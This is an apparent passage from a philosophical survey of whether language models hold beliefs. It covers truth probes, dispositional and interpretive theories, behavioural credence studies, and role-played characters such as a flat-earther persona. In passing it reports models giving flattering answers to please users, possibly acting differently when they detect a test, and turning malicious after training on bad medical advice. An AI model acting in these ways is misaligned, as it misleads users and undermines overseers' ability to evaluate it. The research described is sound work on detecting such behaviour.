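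It is also unclear whether every system must have both belief and acceptance. People need acceptance because they sometimes have to act on what they don't believe. If a model had just one kind of state that responded to both evidence and instructions, there might be no answer to whether that state was belief or acceptance.

### Representing without acting

Goldstein and Levinstein separate two questions: whether language models represent the world, and whether they are disposed to act in the ways belief requires. They think the evidence for representation is strong. Besides Othello-GPT, they cite directions in Llama 2 that encode where places are and when events happened. They also cite Shai and colleagues (2024), who trained transformers on sequences from processes with hidden states. The transformers' activations came to encode the probability of each hidden state, given the sequence so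 far. These probabilities are close to what philosophers call credences, or degrees of belief, and the transformers learned to encode them because they helped with prediction.

On dispositions they reach no verdict. Their main worry is instability, because a small change in a question can change the answer, and a state that guides output under one wording but not another hardly guides it in the way a belief does. One reply they consider is that the underlying beliefs are stable and the model merely says what will please the user. Truth probes ought to be able to test this by finding the belief behind the flattering answer. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, probes trained on ordinary truths did little better than chance at it, so for now the reply has only weak support. (Goldstein and Levinstein also consider treating each conversation as a separate agent, which raises the question of whose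 beliefs these are.)

More recent behavioural evidence makes it more reasonable to say that capable language models have beliefs, but it doesn't identify the internal states that carry them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and used it to predict how the model would respond to new prompts. The predictions were good for highly capable models and generally improved with capability. Coding agents also carry out long plans that are natural to describe in terms of what they believe about the code, though Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the agents' goals come from the user and that each session starts from nothing.

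### If a signal passed every test

No signal has yet met all four conditions well, but one that did would be more than a correlate of belief. A mere by-product could meet the conditions of accuracy, coherence and uniformity, but not use, which requires that changing the signal change the model's answers and recommendations as a change of belief would.

Even a direction that met the uniformity condition would mark "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "Seven is larger than two" in the same way, so a position along it could not be either belief. At most, the signal would be the attitude of taking something to be so, which all the model's beliefs share. The content would have to come from the rest of the activations, and researchers would have to show how the attitude and the content combine. Lewis's suggestion that belief is one state relating people to many propositions requires the same thing.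 Since the signal exists only while the model is processing a sentence, it could be part of an occurrent judgement but not of a lasting belief.

The conditions do not define belief either. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, meant to make the signal useful to people measuring it. A person whose brain marked truths about faces and truths about numbers in unrelated ways would still believe both. They also prefer accuracy to reasonableness mainly because it is easier to test, though they admit that someone who controlled a model's training texts could give it terrible beliefs. All four conditions come in degrees, so a signal can be more or less belief-like, but being identical to a belief does not come in degrees.

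Passing every test would show that the network has an internal state that fills an important part of the role of belief. That might be enough for detecting when a model writes what it takes to be false. To identify the state with a belief, researchers would also have to connect it to particular contents, to whatever in the weights produces it, and to a wider range of actions than answering questions, and show that it follows evidence rather than instructions. Even the best current candidates do not pass every test. The most general truth direction is a poor means of changing what the model writes, and the more effective directions are each specific to a single kind of truth.

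## Belief as a pattern in behaviour

We judge whether a friend believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris by what she says, where she books a hotel, and whether she looks puzzled when someone mentions seeing the tower in Rome. This behaviour may only be evidence of a state inside her. Or having the belief may simply consist in being ready to say, do and feel such things, whatever makes her ready. In that case, a researcher cannot find the belief among the parts of a network, just as a mechanic cannot find horsepower among the parts of an engine.

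### Dispositions

Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) gives the classic version of this view. On his account, to believe that the ice is thin is to be prone to say so, to agree when others say so, to skate warily and to imagine accidents. These are dispositions, facts about what someone would do in certain circumstances. A disposition can persist when it isn't being exercised, as sugar remains soluble while dry, so the theory easily allows for beliefs that last through sleep or between prompts.

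Putnam tried to refute theories of this kind about pain by imagining people who suppress every sign of it. Someone who perfectly concealed a belief would raise the same difficulty. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, avoids it by counting dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise, and to undergo mental changes, such as drawing a conclusion, as well as dispositions to outward behaviour. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is disposed to say so if asked, refuse to wear them and feel revolted at the sight of them. But she may keep quiet in front of a sensitive friend, or wear a pair to put off a suitor. No finite list covers all these dispositions and exceptions, but people who understand the word "believe" can keep extending it.

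Schwitzgebel calls the view *superficialism*, because on this view brain states and low-level architecture are not part of what it is to have a belief. He compares beliefs with character traits. An extravert's brain produces her behaviour, but she would be just as extraverted if something else produced the same behaviour.

He supports this partly with imagined cases. If an alien with completely different insides recoiled from an advertisement for plaid dungarees and would buy them only as a joke, most people would say it believed the dungarees were hideous. He also argues from the purpose of the word "believe". Suppose people said that Trina believes the dungarees are hideous, but that Jordan, whose insides differ, merely "schmelieves" it. They would soon want a third word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, since that is what matters when choosing a birthday present, and they would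 use this word as we now use "believe".

The argument from usefulness is good for everyday purposes, but someone who wants to change a model's opinion by editing its weights needs to know what produces the opinion. Schwitzgebel could reply that this is knowledge of a belief's causes, much as a surgeon might know what causes a person's extraversion.

Because Schwitzgebel's account of belief includes conscious experience, he would count a system without it as a borderline believer at best. For practical use, he proposes "belief*", which drops this requirement. A language model believes* something if it consistently says so when asked, often relies on it where it is relevant, rarely denies it, draws the obvious conclusions, and keeps doing all this until it meets contrary evidence. In March 2025, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic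 table. It answered iron and then, a few lines later, cobalt. He thought it probably had no belief* on the matter, although models were already very stable about the capital of France. Models have become much more reliable since then, so the example is now more useful for explaining the standard than for judging what models can do.

Robots make talk of belief harder to avoid. Suppose a nursing robot left pills in a drawer and someone moved them. If the robot goes to the drawer, finds it empty and asks who took the pills, it is natural to say that it believed they were there. Schwitzgebel expects people to stop using the asterisk, until the new use of the word seems literal.

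### Beliefs as tools of prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) is about systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs to them. An observer assumes that the system is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if the beliefs were true. Dennett calls this taking the *intentional stance*. Someone taking this stance can predict that a chess program will capture an undefended queen without having seen the program's code.

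Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) relates that Dennett at first treated the stance as a practical matter and left open whether the system *really* had beliefs. By the time of *True Believers* (1981), he had dropped that reservation and held that to be a believer is just to be a system whose behaviour people can predict reliably and extensively in this way.

This can make beliefs sound like convenient fictions. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) answers by comparing beliefs to centres of gravity. A doughnut's centre of gravity is in the hole, so nobody would look for it by cutting up the doughnut, yet physicists have good reason to take centres of gravity seriously. Dennett contrasts them with his "lost sock centre", the middle of the smallest sphere around every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless.

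His test for whether a pattern is real uses pictures of 900 black and white dots. A program printed the same five black squares in each and added random noise, from very little to enough to hide the squares completely. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A shorter way is to describe the squares and then list the dots that don't fit. If noise flips each dot with probability p, an efficient list of the exceptions takes about 900 × H(p) bits, where

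H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With 1% noise the list takes about 73 bits, and with 25% noise about 730. At 50% it takes the full 900, so describing the squares saves no bits. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

In the same way, "the model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" can replace a long list of what the model would say to thousands of prompts. The model could have the belief despite giving a few odd answers, which are like stray dots. But compressibility is an easy standard to meet, since the path of a falling stone is also highly compressible and nobody needs beliefs to describe it. Ascribing a belief to the model is better supported if it improves on the descriptions available without it.

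### Writing a belief into a brain

The rival view is that beliefs are sentences in a code inside the head. In Big Think's *Why We Can’t Think Outside the Belief Box*, Dennett calls this idea "eternally appealing". On this view, learning that giraffes are mammals adds a sentence to a kind of library. Stich explains in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences* that defenders offer the view as the best hypothesis about what beliefs are, not as part of the ordinary concept of belief. If they are right, a sufficiently skilled neurologist could read someone's beliefs or write new ones.

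In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, Dennett (1975) imagines a surgeon who alters the brain of Tom, an only child, to insert the sentence "I have an older brother living in Cleveland". When a friend in a bar asks whether he has any brothers or sisters, Tom says he has a brother in Cleveland. When the friend asks for the brother's name, Tom may catch himself and say that he has no brother and can't think why he said so. Or he may insist that he is an only child with an older brother. In the first case, his other beliefs have wiped out the inserted sentence as soon as it appeared. In the second, he is too confused to count as believing it. Either way, the surgeon has given Tom a tendency to say he has a brother but not the belief that he has one.

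Implanting claims in language models sometimes had similar results, as with the model that used a false law of gravity in calculations but rejected it on reflection. Tom's case shows that nobody could recognise a belief from the inserted sentence alone. Anyone who decoded such sentences would have to check the translation against what the person says and does. A defender of the view that beliefs are inner sentences can still reply that a sentence must have the right connections with everything else in the brain to count as a belief.

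### Working out beliefs from scratch

Davidson called the task of finding out what a stranger believes and means *radical interpretation*. The interpreter knows nothing of the stranger's language and has only his behaviour as evidence. If the stranger says "Es regnet" whenever it rains, he may mean that it is raining and be right, or mean that it is dry and always be wrong. The interpreter can rule out the second possibility only by assuming that people are mostly right about such obvious things. So she assumes that the stranger is mostly rational and right in order to identify his beliefs, rather than discovering this afterwards.

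By contrast, Lewis's interpreter can also use the physical facts about Karl's brain. Chalmers notes that this makes Lewis's version compatible with looking inside a system, whereas Davidson's belongs to a more behaviourist tradition with Dennett and the philosopher W. V. Quine. Lewis's interpreter uses the internal facts as some of the premises from which she works out what Karl believes, but she need not find a separate state for each belief.

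Chalmers proposes a computational version for artificial systems that starts from the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and the relevant facts about its environment. The aim is *thought logging*, a running list of the system's attitudes. In his chess example, the log records the goal of winning, a judgement with a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A fuller log would also give the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism that produced it.

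No log of attitudes could be complete, because someone who believes that the tower is in Paris arguably also believes that it is in Paris or on the moon, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgements, or letting users search for the attitudes they care about. Lewis thought of his problem as an idealisation, because nobody knows all the physical facts about a person. Researchers know nearly all the computational facts about a network, but they have no complete theory for deriving attitudes from those facts. A log would also leave open whether attitudes are identical to internal states, since an entry could refer to one internal state or summarise many dispositions.

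### When two interpretations fit equally well

Behaviour may not determine a single set of beliefs and desires. Suppose someone has to choose between options whose results depend on whether it rains. Let r be the value of an option if it rains, and d its value if it stays dry. On one interpretation, she thinks that rain has a probability of 0.5 and ranks options by

0.5r + 0.5d

On another, she thinks that rain has a probability of only 0.25, but cares three times as much about whatever happens in the rain:

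0.25 × 3r + 0.75d = 0.75r + 0.75d

The second total is always 1.5 times the first, so the two interpretations predict the same choices. Asking her how likely rain is would help only if she said what she thinks, which is a further assumption about what she believes and wants.

An interpreter would normally prefer the first interpretation, because it is strange to care three times as much about everything that happens in the rain. This reason depends on which sets of desires make sense, and it may not always be enough to decide between interpretations. According to a 2015 summary on the blog New Savanna, Dennett thinks that in the unlikely event that two interpretations made equally good sense of everything a system did, no deeper fact would make one of them correct.

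Someone who identifies beliefs with internal states has reason to disagree. If one part of a network encoded 0.25 and another part multiplied by three, that would seem to favour the second interpretation. This is perhaps the clearest practical difference between the two views, because the internal evidence would bear on a question that no behaviour could settle.

### One number behind sixteen answers

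Smolin and Wilder, in their study of September 2026, tested whether ascribing a degree of belief to a language model helps to predict its decisions. They used three subjects: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each subject they took 500 cases and asked nine models sixteen separate questions about every case:

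| Type of question | Number | Example for kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement of likelihood | 3 | Give the probability that the patient has the disease |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should this patient have a screening test? |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 10% |
| Bet | 4 | Win 9 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a case is 9 times as bad as a needless test |

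The last three examples are the same problem in different words. The bet is worth taking when 9p − (1 − p) is above zero, or when p is above 10%, and the costs lead to the same threshold.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all sixteen answers. For a decision with threshold τ, the chance that the model says yes is given by

logit Pr(yes) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

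where logit(x) is the logarithm of x/(1 − x). Suppose α is 0, β is 2 and the threshold is 10%. A model with z = 0.1 would then recommend screening half the time, one with z = 0.3 about 94% of the time, and one with z = 0.03 about 7% of the time. The restriction to such simple formulas is important, because a sufficiently complicated formula could extract almost any behaviour from a single number.

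They fitted the formulas on some cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they inferred z from the three judgements of likelihood and predicted the thirteen decisions, or did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80–95% of the time (guessing would give 50%) and accounted for 60–90% of the variation. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement.

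Smolin and Wilder fitted the formulas on two of the three ways of wording the decision and tested them on the third, and did the same with the three subjects. The predictions for capable models remained accurate in both tests. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers combined. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the same decision was presented as a bet, but this effect was largely absent in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

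The results are good evidence of the kind of pattern Dennett describes. But a hospital's risk calculator would also pass much of this test if it computed a probability from a patient's age and blood pressure and compared it with whatever threshold the doctor entered. Either the calculator has a simple belief about the patient, as Dennett might accept, or belief requires a wider pattern. The decisions were also single choices about one question, and Smolin and Wilder want tests on other kinds of task. They write that whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state is "a broader question that we do not attempt to resolve".

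### Behaviour first

Friedman and Duede think researchers should study behaviour across varied settings before trying to match internal states with beliefs. They draw on an argument about neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues (2017), who doubt that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. One has to see birds flap their wings before asking what feathers contribute.

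Another example is about fish that sense their surroundings with an electric field. Researchers had studied these fish with signals that covered the whole body. By watching the fish hunt, they learned that such signals mostly come from other fish, whereas prey produce narrow ones. When they tried narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as a language model's environment. Researchers can vary the model's training and standing instructions, the type of prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation is in its context. The tests should be *severe*, meaning that the model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. Asking where the Eiffel Tower is would be a poor test of belief, because a model that merely accepted the claim would also pass.

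Friedman and Duede give the example of Geng and colleagues (2025), who asked models for their opinions on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then let them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated the issue or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that one can report this result, and worry about it, without deciding whether the models have beliefs.

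That makes the programme useful for safety, but it also means the programme can succeed without establishing what a belief is. The fish example supports combining the two kinds of research more than postponing one, because observing behaviour led to the discovery of a mechanism. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods can contribute, though they expect behaviour to provide most of the answers.

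### The right answers from a giant table

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) contains the best-known case against defining intelligence by behaviour. Imagine a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Whatever someone types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins in the same way and prints the next line. It would pass any test of conversation lasting an hour. Yet it does no reasoning, and Block thought that it had no more intelligence than a toaster. The same example can be used against behavioural theories of belief:

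1. The machine would say everything that someone who believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris would say.
2. The machine does not believe anything.
3. So saying, and being disposed to say, the right things is not enough for belief.

No one could build the machine, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ inputs of only 20 tokens, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. But the argument only requires the machine to be conceivable, because behavioural theories are about what belief is.

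A behaviourist could reject the second premise, though few people would find that easy. Schwitzgebel can say that the machine lacks a believer's experiences, but he needs another answer for belief*. He could add that the behaviour must not come from a look-up table. This gives up the claim that internal workings never matter, but it concedes little to the identity theory, because ruling out one kind of mechanism does not require every believer to share another kind.

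Language models are not lookup tables, or at least not always. Yetman's *Representation in large language models* argues that a table can return only what someone has put into it. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, for example, has no entry for 13 × 12. When Li and colleagues trained a version of Othello-GPT on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games, compared with 99.99% for the normally trained version.

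Yetman also describes a test by Patel and Pavlick (2022), who gave a model sixty examples that matched numerical colour codes with names, then asked it to name other colours. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. They then shifted all the pairings together, so that each code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model could hardly have memorised these pairings, yet it scored 36%. When they scrambled the pairings at random, it scored 13%.

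These results are strong evidence against a pure look-up table in those tasks, but Yetman denies that any behaviour proves which internal mechanism produced it. A driver who reaches a school by an unfamiliar route may have used a map, tried every street, or followed a rule such as taking every second right turn.

### Internal evidence without identity

Someone who thinks that belief is a pattern of dispositions can still learn about a network's beliefs by looking inside it. An engineer can tell from the structure of a glass that it would break if dropped. The structure is evidence that the glass is fragile, but it is not what fragility is, since a biscuit has a different structure and is fragile too. Likewise, a truth probe could provide evidence of what a model would say or do in untested situations. This would be especially useful if the model behaved differently when it detected a test.

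The two views would disagree about a model that treated a statement as true in every possible situation, even though a probe marked the statement as false. A dispositionalist would say that the model believes the statement and that the probe is misleading. Someone who identified disbelief with the state that the probe detects would have to say that the model disbelieves it. Researchers can never check every situation, so supporters of either view would have reason to look for one in which the model's behaviour agreed with the probe.

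Schwitzgebel answers the objection that beliefs cause behaviour and patterns cannot by pointing out that people say a glass broke because it was fragile, so "because" does not always refer to a hidden part. This reply works less well for Inspector Clouseau, who had two beliefs that would each have led him to the same conclusion. He had the dispositions that go with both beliefs, so they do not determine which one he used. Schwitzgebel thinks that counting the beliefs a person has stored and accessed is a false puzzle, so he might say that there is no answer. That counts against his view for anyone who thinks that Clouseau reasoned in one way and not the other.

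### Attempts to explain the beliefs away

If language models' behaviour supports ascribing beliefs to them, sceptics need a reason to discount that evidence. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two strategies for doing so. The first is to cite failures, on the grounds that a model that really had an ability should succeed wherever that ability is enough. If it fails after a small change in wording, its earlier success probably had another explanation, as with a student who has memorised the answers.

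Grzankowski and colleagues accept this form of argument but think a single failure is rarely decisive. Models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive words in chunks rather than as separate letters, a limitation more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People make comparable mistakes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the story is about Noah. Sceptics also have to decide which differences between models and people matter. Humans feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, but it is unclear whether having beliefs requires that discomfort.

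This defence relies on a distinction between having an ability and showing it, which is easier to draw if the ability is something internal. For a dispositionalist, a failure is a gap in the pattern that makes up the belief. She can excuse a failure only if something interfered, and if she had to excuse too many, there would be no pattern left to count as the belief.

The second strategy appeals to how models came about or how they work. Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish four versions:

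| | Mental states are unnecessary | Mental states are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Because of training | The model reports experiences because its training text contained such reports | The model lacks understanding because it never learned by sharing thoughts with a listener |
| Because of the mechanism | The model seems to assert things only because it predicts the next token, so it needs no beliefs | The model cannot feel pain because it only multiplies matrices and has no body |

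The arguments in the first column work only if the simpler explanation competes with the mental one and is better. Often the two are compatible. For example, a model may have to reason to predict the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". The simpler explanation is also not always better. Matrix multiplication would explain any output equally well, so it cannot be used to predict which problems a model will solve. However, Grzankowski and colleagues think that training plausibly explains away a model's reports of conscious experience.

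The arguments in the second column depend on disputed claims about what a mind requires. It is also hard to show that a model has never learned to represent what its readers think, particularly after training on human preferences.

Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that neither strategy rules out mental states in general. They defend a "modest inflationism", on which people's readiness to ascribe beliefs to models is some evidence that models have them, though further findings could overturn it. This evidence is fairly weak, since models learned to write from people who have beliefs and would sound like them whether or not the models had beliefs too. They accept ascriptions of belief but are more cautious about consciousness, because some plausible accounts of belief require much less than consciousness does. Their main example is Fodor's account, on which a belief is an internal state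 with a content and the right causal powers. Even a model that behaved perfectly would not have a belief in this sense unless it had such a state.

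## Whether the belief belongs to the network or to the character it plays

Whether belief is an internal state or a pattern in behaviour, something has to have it. With people, it is seldom hard to identify what has the belief, but a language model can speak as many different characters. Suppose a company's instructions tell a model to speak as Walter, who is convinced that the Earth is flat. A user asks what would happen to someone who kept sailing west, and the model replies that he would come to a wall of ice. Without the instructions, the same model would have said that he would eventually return to where he started.

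At least three things could be the believer here:

| Possible believer | What it would believe | What might carry the belief |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | The Earth is round, judging by most of its conversations | Whatever in the weights leads to "round" |
| The run of the network that handles this conversation | Unclear, because it may draw on both answers | The activations computed so far |
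| Walter | The Earth is flat | Activations that mark "flat" as Walter's view, if there are any |

### The network and the conversation

The network has the advantage that its weights stay the same across roles. But Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, denies that users are talking to the network. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report his reasons: a model is an abstract function that might never run, it does not change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no coherent set of beliefs fits it. The lack of change hardly matters for Walter, because nobody expects a belief about the Earth's shape to change between conversations. The varied behaviour is a better objection, though one could answer that a network that says "flat" only when instructed to is fairly consistent about the Earth.

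The computer that produces Walter's replies is not a good candidate either. Companies often spread one conversation over several machines and run many conversations on one machine. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2025) concludes that the lasting speaker is an illusion, since one reply may be computed in Vancouver and the next in Virginia. Chalmers instead takes the speaker to be a virtual entity tied to the thread of the conversation. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats his comparison of this entity to an online shopping cart, which also depends on machines around the world. Chalmers says the entity has "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether they are real beliefs.

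Birch thinks that little besides the written transcript connects one step of a conversation with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention passes on much more. For every token, each attention layer stores vectors that the model can use when it processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, these vectors give the 101st token 64,000 links to earlier tokens (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens). When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, a feature for the final word, "rabbit", was active before the model began the second line and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

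If the conversation moves to another machine running the same model, that machine can recompute almost the same vectors from the transcript. But if a different model takes over, it computes different vectors, and Beckmann and Butlin think a different mind has replaced the first. On Chalmers's view, the same thread continues. Walter's conversation could then be a case of multiple realisation within a single believer, whose belief was carried by one internal state before the switch and by an unrelated one afterwards.

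### The character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, attribute beliefs only to the character, and only as part of the role. A network trained on human text continues a conversation as the kind of person described might. They argue that the network itself has no beliefs, "not even simulated versions". They consider everything it says to be role-play, including the statement that Paris is the capital of France, which it makes while playing a knowledgeable assistant.

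Shanahan and colleagues also doubt that the network settles on one definite character. Suppose a user asks a model to think of an object and tries to guess it in twenty questions. If the user gives up and has the model generate its final answer several times, it may name different objects, all consistent with its earlier replies, because it had not chosen one. Similarly, Walter might say on one attempt that the ice wall is fifty metres high and on another that it is a mile high. In that case, there was no earlier belief about the wall's height for researchers to find. They note that a model could avoid this by writing down its choice in a hidden monologue, and many current models do reason in writing before they answer.

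Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, objects that role play normally requires an actor. An angry character on stage sounds angry because an actor with real beliefs and intentions makes him sound that way. If nobody with beliefs is playing Walter, it is puzzling that treating him as a believer predicts his replies so well. One answer is that the network recombines patterns from human writing. Shevlin finds this plausible for early models but not for assistants that search the web, take in new information and work with other agents. He suggests that such systems may have beliefs in a limited, graded sense. The objection shows that something must hold information about how flat-earthers talk, but this may not require beliefs like an actor's.

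Beckmann and Butlin describe the *persona selection model*, a 2026 account by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. On this account, a network first learns to predict text by working out what sort of person would have written it. Later training makes one of these characters, the helpful assistant, much more likely than the rest. The actor might then be the assistant, which is itself a character but appears without anyone asking for it.

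Lu and colleagues (2026) found some internal evidence for this. They had three models play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. In Gemma 2 27B, four directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The main direction was similar in all three models, with teachers and librarians at one end and ghosts and demons at the other. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish stable *personas*, such as the assistant, from shallower roles, such as Darwin. By this distinction, Walter is a role that the assistant is playing.

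*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) helps to decide between the two. Keeling and Street imagine two people playing Dungeons & Dragons, one as a queen and the other as a bard. One can predict much of the game by ascribing beliefs to the queen and the bard. But the players' own beliefs explain the game equally well, with two minds instead of four, and also explain what happens when someone breaks character. The queen and the bard therefore have no minds of their own. They think that the assistant does have a mind of its own, because they see no coherent mind behind it that could explain its behaviour instead.

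By the same reasoning, Walter is like the queen. If the assistant believes that the Earth is round and wants to follow its instructions, that explains both Walter's lines and why the model changes its answer when the user says that the game is over and asks for help with a real voyage. But this explanation works only if the model actually drops the role.

### Separate records of two opinions

Someone who puts her keys in a drawer and leaves will look for them there, even if a friend has moved them to a coat. To predict this, a model has to represent both where the keys are and where she thinks they are. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) argues that language models represent both. A model playing a character called Walter might likewise have one state for "the Earth is round" and another for "Walter thinks it is flat".

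In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested something close to this with 15 characters from the past. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would probably have believed that an aether transmits light waves. A truth probe scored the statements on a scale where 0 was the average for false statements and 1 was the average for true ones.

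With instructions alone, Llama 3.3 70B took on the character's identity in every test, but its internal representation of truth changed little. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained the model in three ways. The first used 300 answers in character. The second took longer, teaching the model the character's outlook and having it describe itself in character. The third, for comparison, used bad medical advice, which can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects.

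| Training | Rise in truth score | Model defended the claim when challenged | Model reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is only roughly comparable, because it covers other false claims, including denials of historical atrocities. After training on the 300 answers, the model often withdrew a false claim while still speaking as the character. This suggests it was playing a part without adopting the character's opinions. The longer training had a deeper effect, and the model also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than before.

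Sturgeon and colleagues fitted another probe to predict which falsehoods a character would have believed. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular, so the angle shows only that the probes detect different things. Still, we would expect this result if the model represented the character's beliefs separately from its own assessment of what is true.

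### A direction that changes with the role

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a much larger effect. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions with each possible answer and looked for a direction that separated right answers from wrong ones. Their measure was

margin = Σ (score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer)

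summed over the questions. A negative margin means that, overall, the wrong answers lie further towards the "true" side. They also trained the probe on examples in which the prompt told the model to answer everything backwards, so that it would not simply detect which answer the model was supposed to give.

They then inserted a prewritten conversation in which the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin became negative for questions about that conversation but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on the general questions. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as the model took each side. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect.

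If Walter's conversation worked this way, "the Earth is flat" would be on the "true" side while he was speaking, and "Paris is in France" would stay there too. If the direction showed the network's own beliefs, those beliefs would have to change whenever the role changed. Lampinen and colleagues think role play is a better explanation, partly because replaying a script written by another model had much the same effect as a conversation with Gemma itself. But they measured activations after the answer was given, so they could not establish whether this signal influenced the answer.

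The two studies are hard to compare. Sturgeon and colleagues placed their statements in the user's messages, where the character might not be active. Beckmann and Butlin monitored Qwen 3 32B during a conversation in which it came to describe itself as conscious, and its position on the assistant direction during the user's messages hardly depended on which character was replying. But Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results with the statements in the model's own messages, so placement is probably not the whole explanation. The studies also used different models, subjects and lengths of conversation. Researchers could separate these factors by asking one model about the Earth's shape after a single instruction and again after twenty replies as Walter.

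In a second experiment, Beckmann and Butlin altered the vectors that Qwen had stored while speaking as the conscious character, but not the words of the conversation. When they asked Qwen who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten with the original vectors, and a "language model" every time with the altered ones. The experiment covered only one model and one conversation, but it suggests that a character can depend on internal states that researchers can change.

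### Actors, suppositions and divided minds

Context also makes it hard to tell from behaviour what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise, and they suspect that the instruction had changed its belief about itself. An observer who knows that a dog wants food can often work out from its actions where it thinks the food is. It is harder to tell what a model believes when it says that the Earth is flat, because it may have changed its belief, or it may have kept its belief and be following an instruction to play a character who thinks the Earth is flat.

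We can also be unsure whether a human actor believes what his character says, but we can look at how he behaves offstage. He may argue convincingly for a flat Earth every evening and book a flight around the world the next morning. His brain stores both his own belief and his knowledge of the part, and people don't generally treat this as an objection to identifying beliefs with brain states. For a network, the closest equivalent to offstage behavior is what it does in other conversations, or in the same conversation after the role ends.

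A model that uses Walter's opinion in its answers but withdraws it when challenged also resembles someone supposing a claim for the sake of argument. A teacher may suppose that the Earth is flat to show that the Sun would then rise everywhere at once. She reasons from the claim but gives it up when the lesson ends.

The result of the longer character training looks more like a divided mind. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but often do not work out who did it or why. Shevlin cites Egan's (2008) suggestion that such states are halfway between belief and imagination. A state can respond to evidence, support inferences and guide action to different degrees, so there may be no definite point at which a model playing Walter starts to believe what he says.

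### Specifying the believer

Suppose researchers find a state v that encodes "the Earth is round" and a state w that encodes "Walter thinks the Earth is flat". Altering w should change Walter's replies but not what the model says after the role ends, and altering v should do the reverse. If both interventions had these effects, v could be the assistant's belief about the Earth, and w would be part of a true belief about Walter, not a false belief about the Earth. Role play would then be no objection to identifying beliefs with internal states, as long as researchers said whose beliefs they meant.

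The results of Lampinen and colleagues suggest that one direction in the network's activations may represent the judgment of whichever character is speaking. If so, a claim that a belief is identical to an internal state would have to specify the character as well as the weights. That narrower claim could still be true, because each occurrence of the state could be the belief of the character speaking at that moment. The network might also have a lasting disposition, stored in its weights, to say "round".

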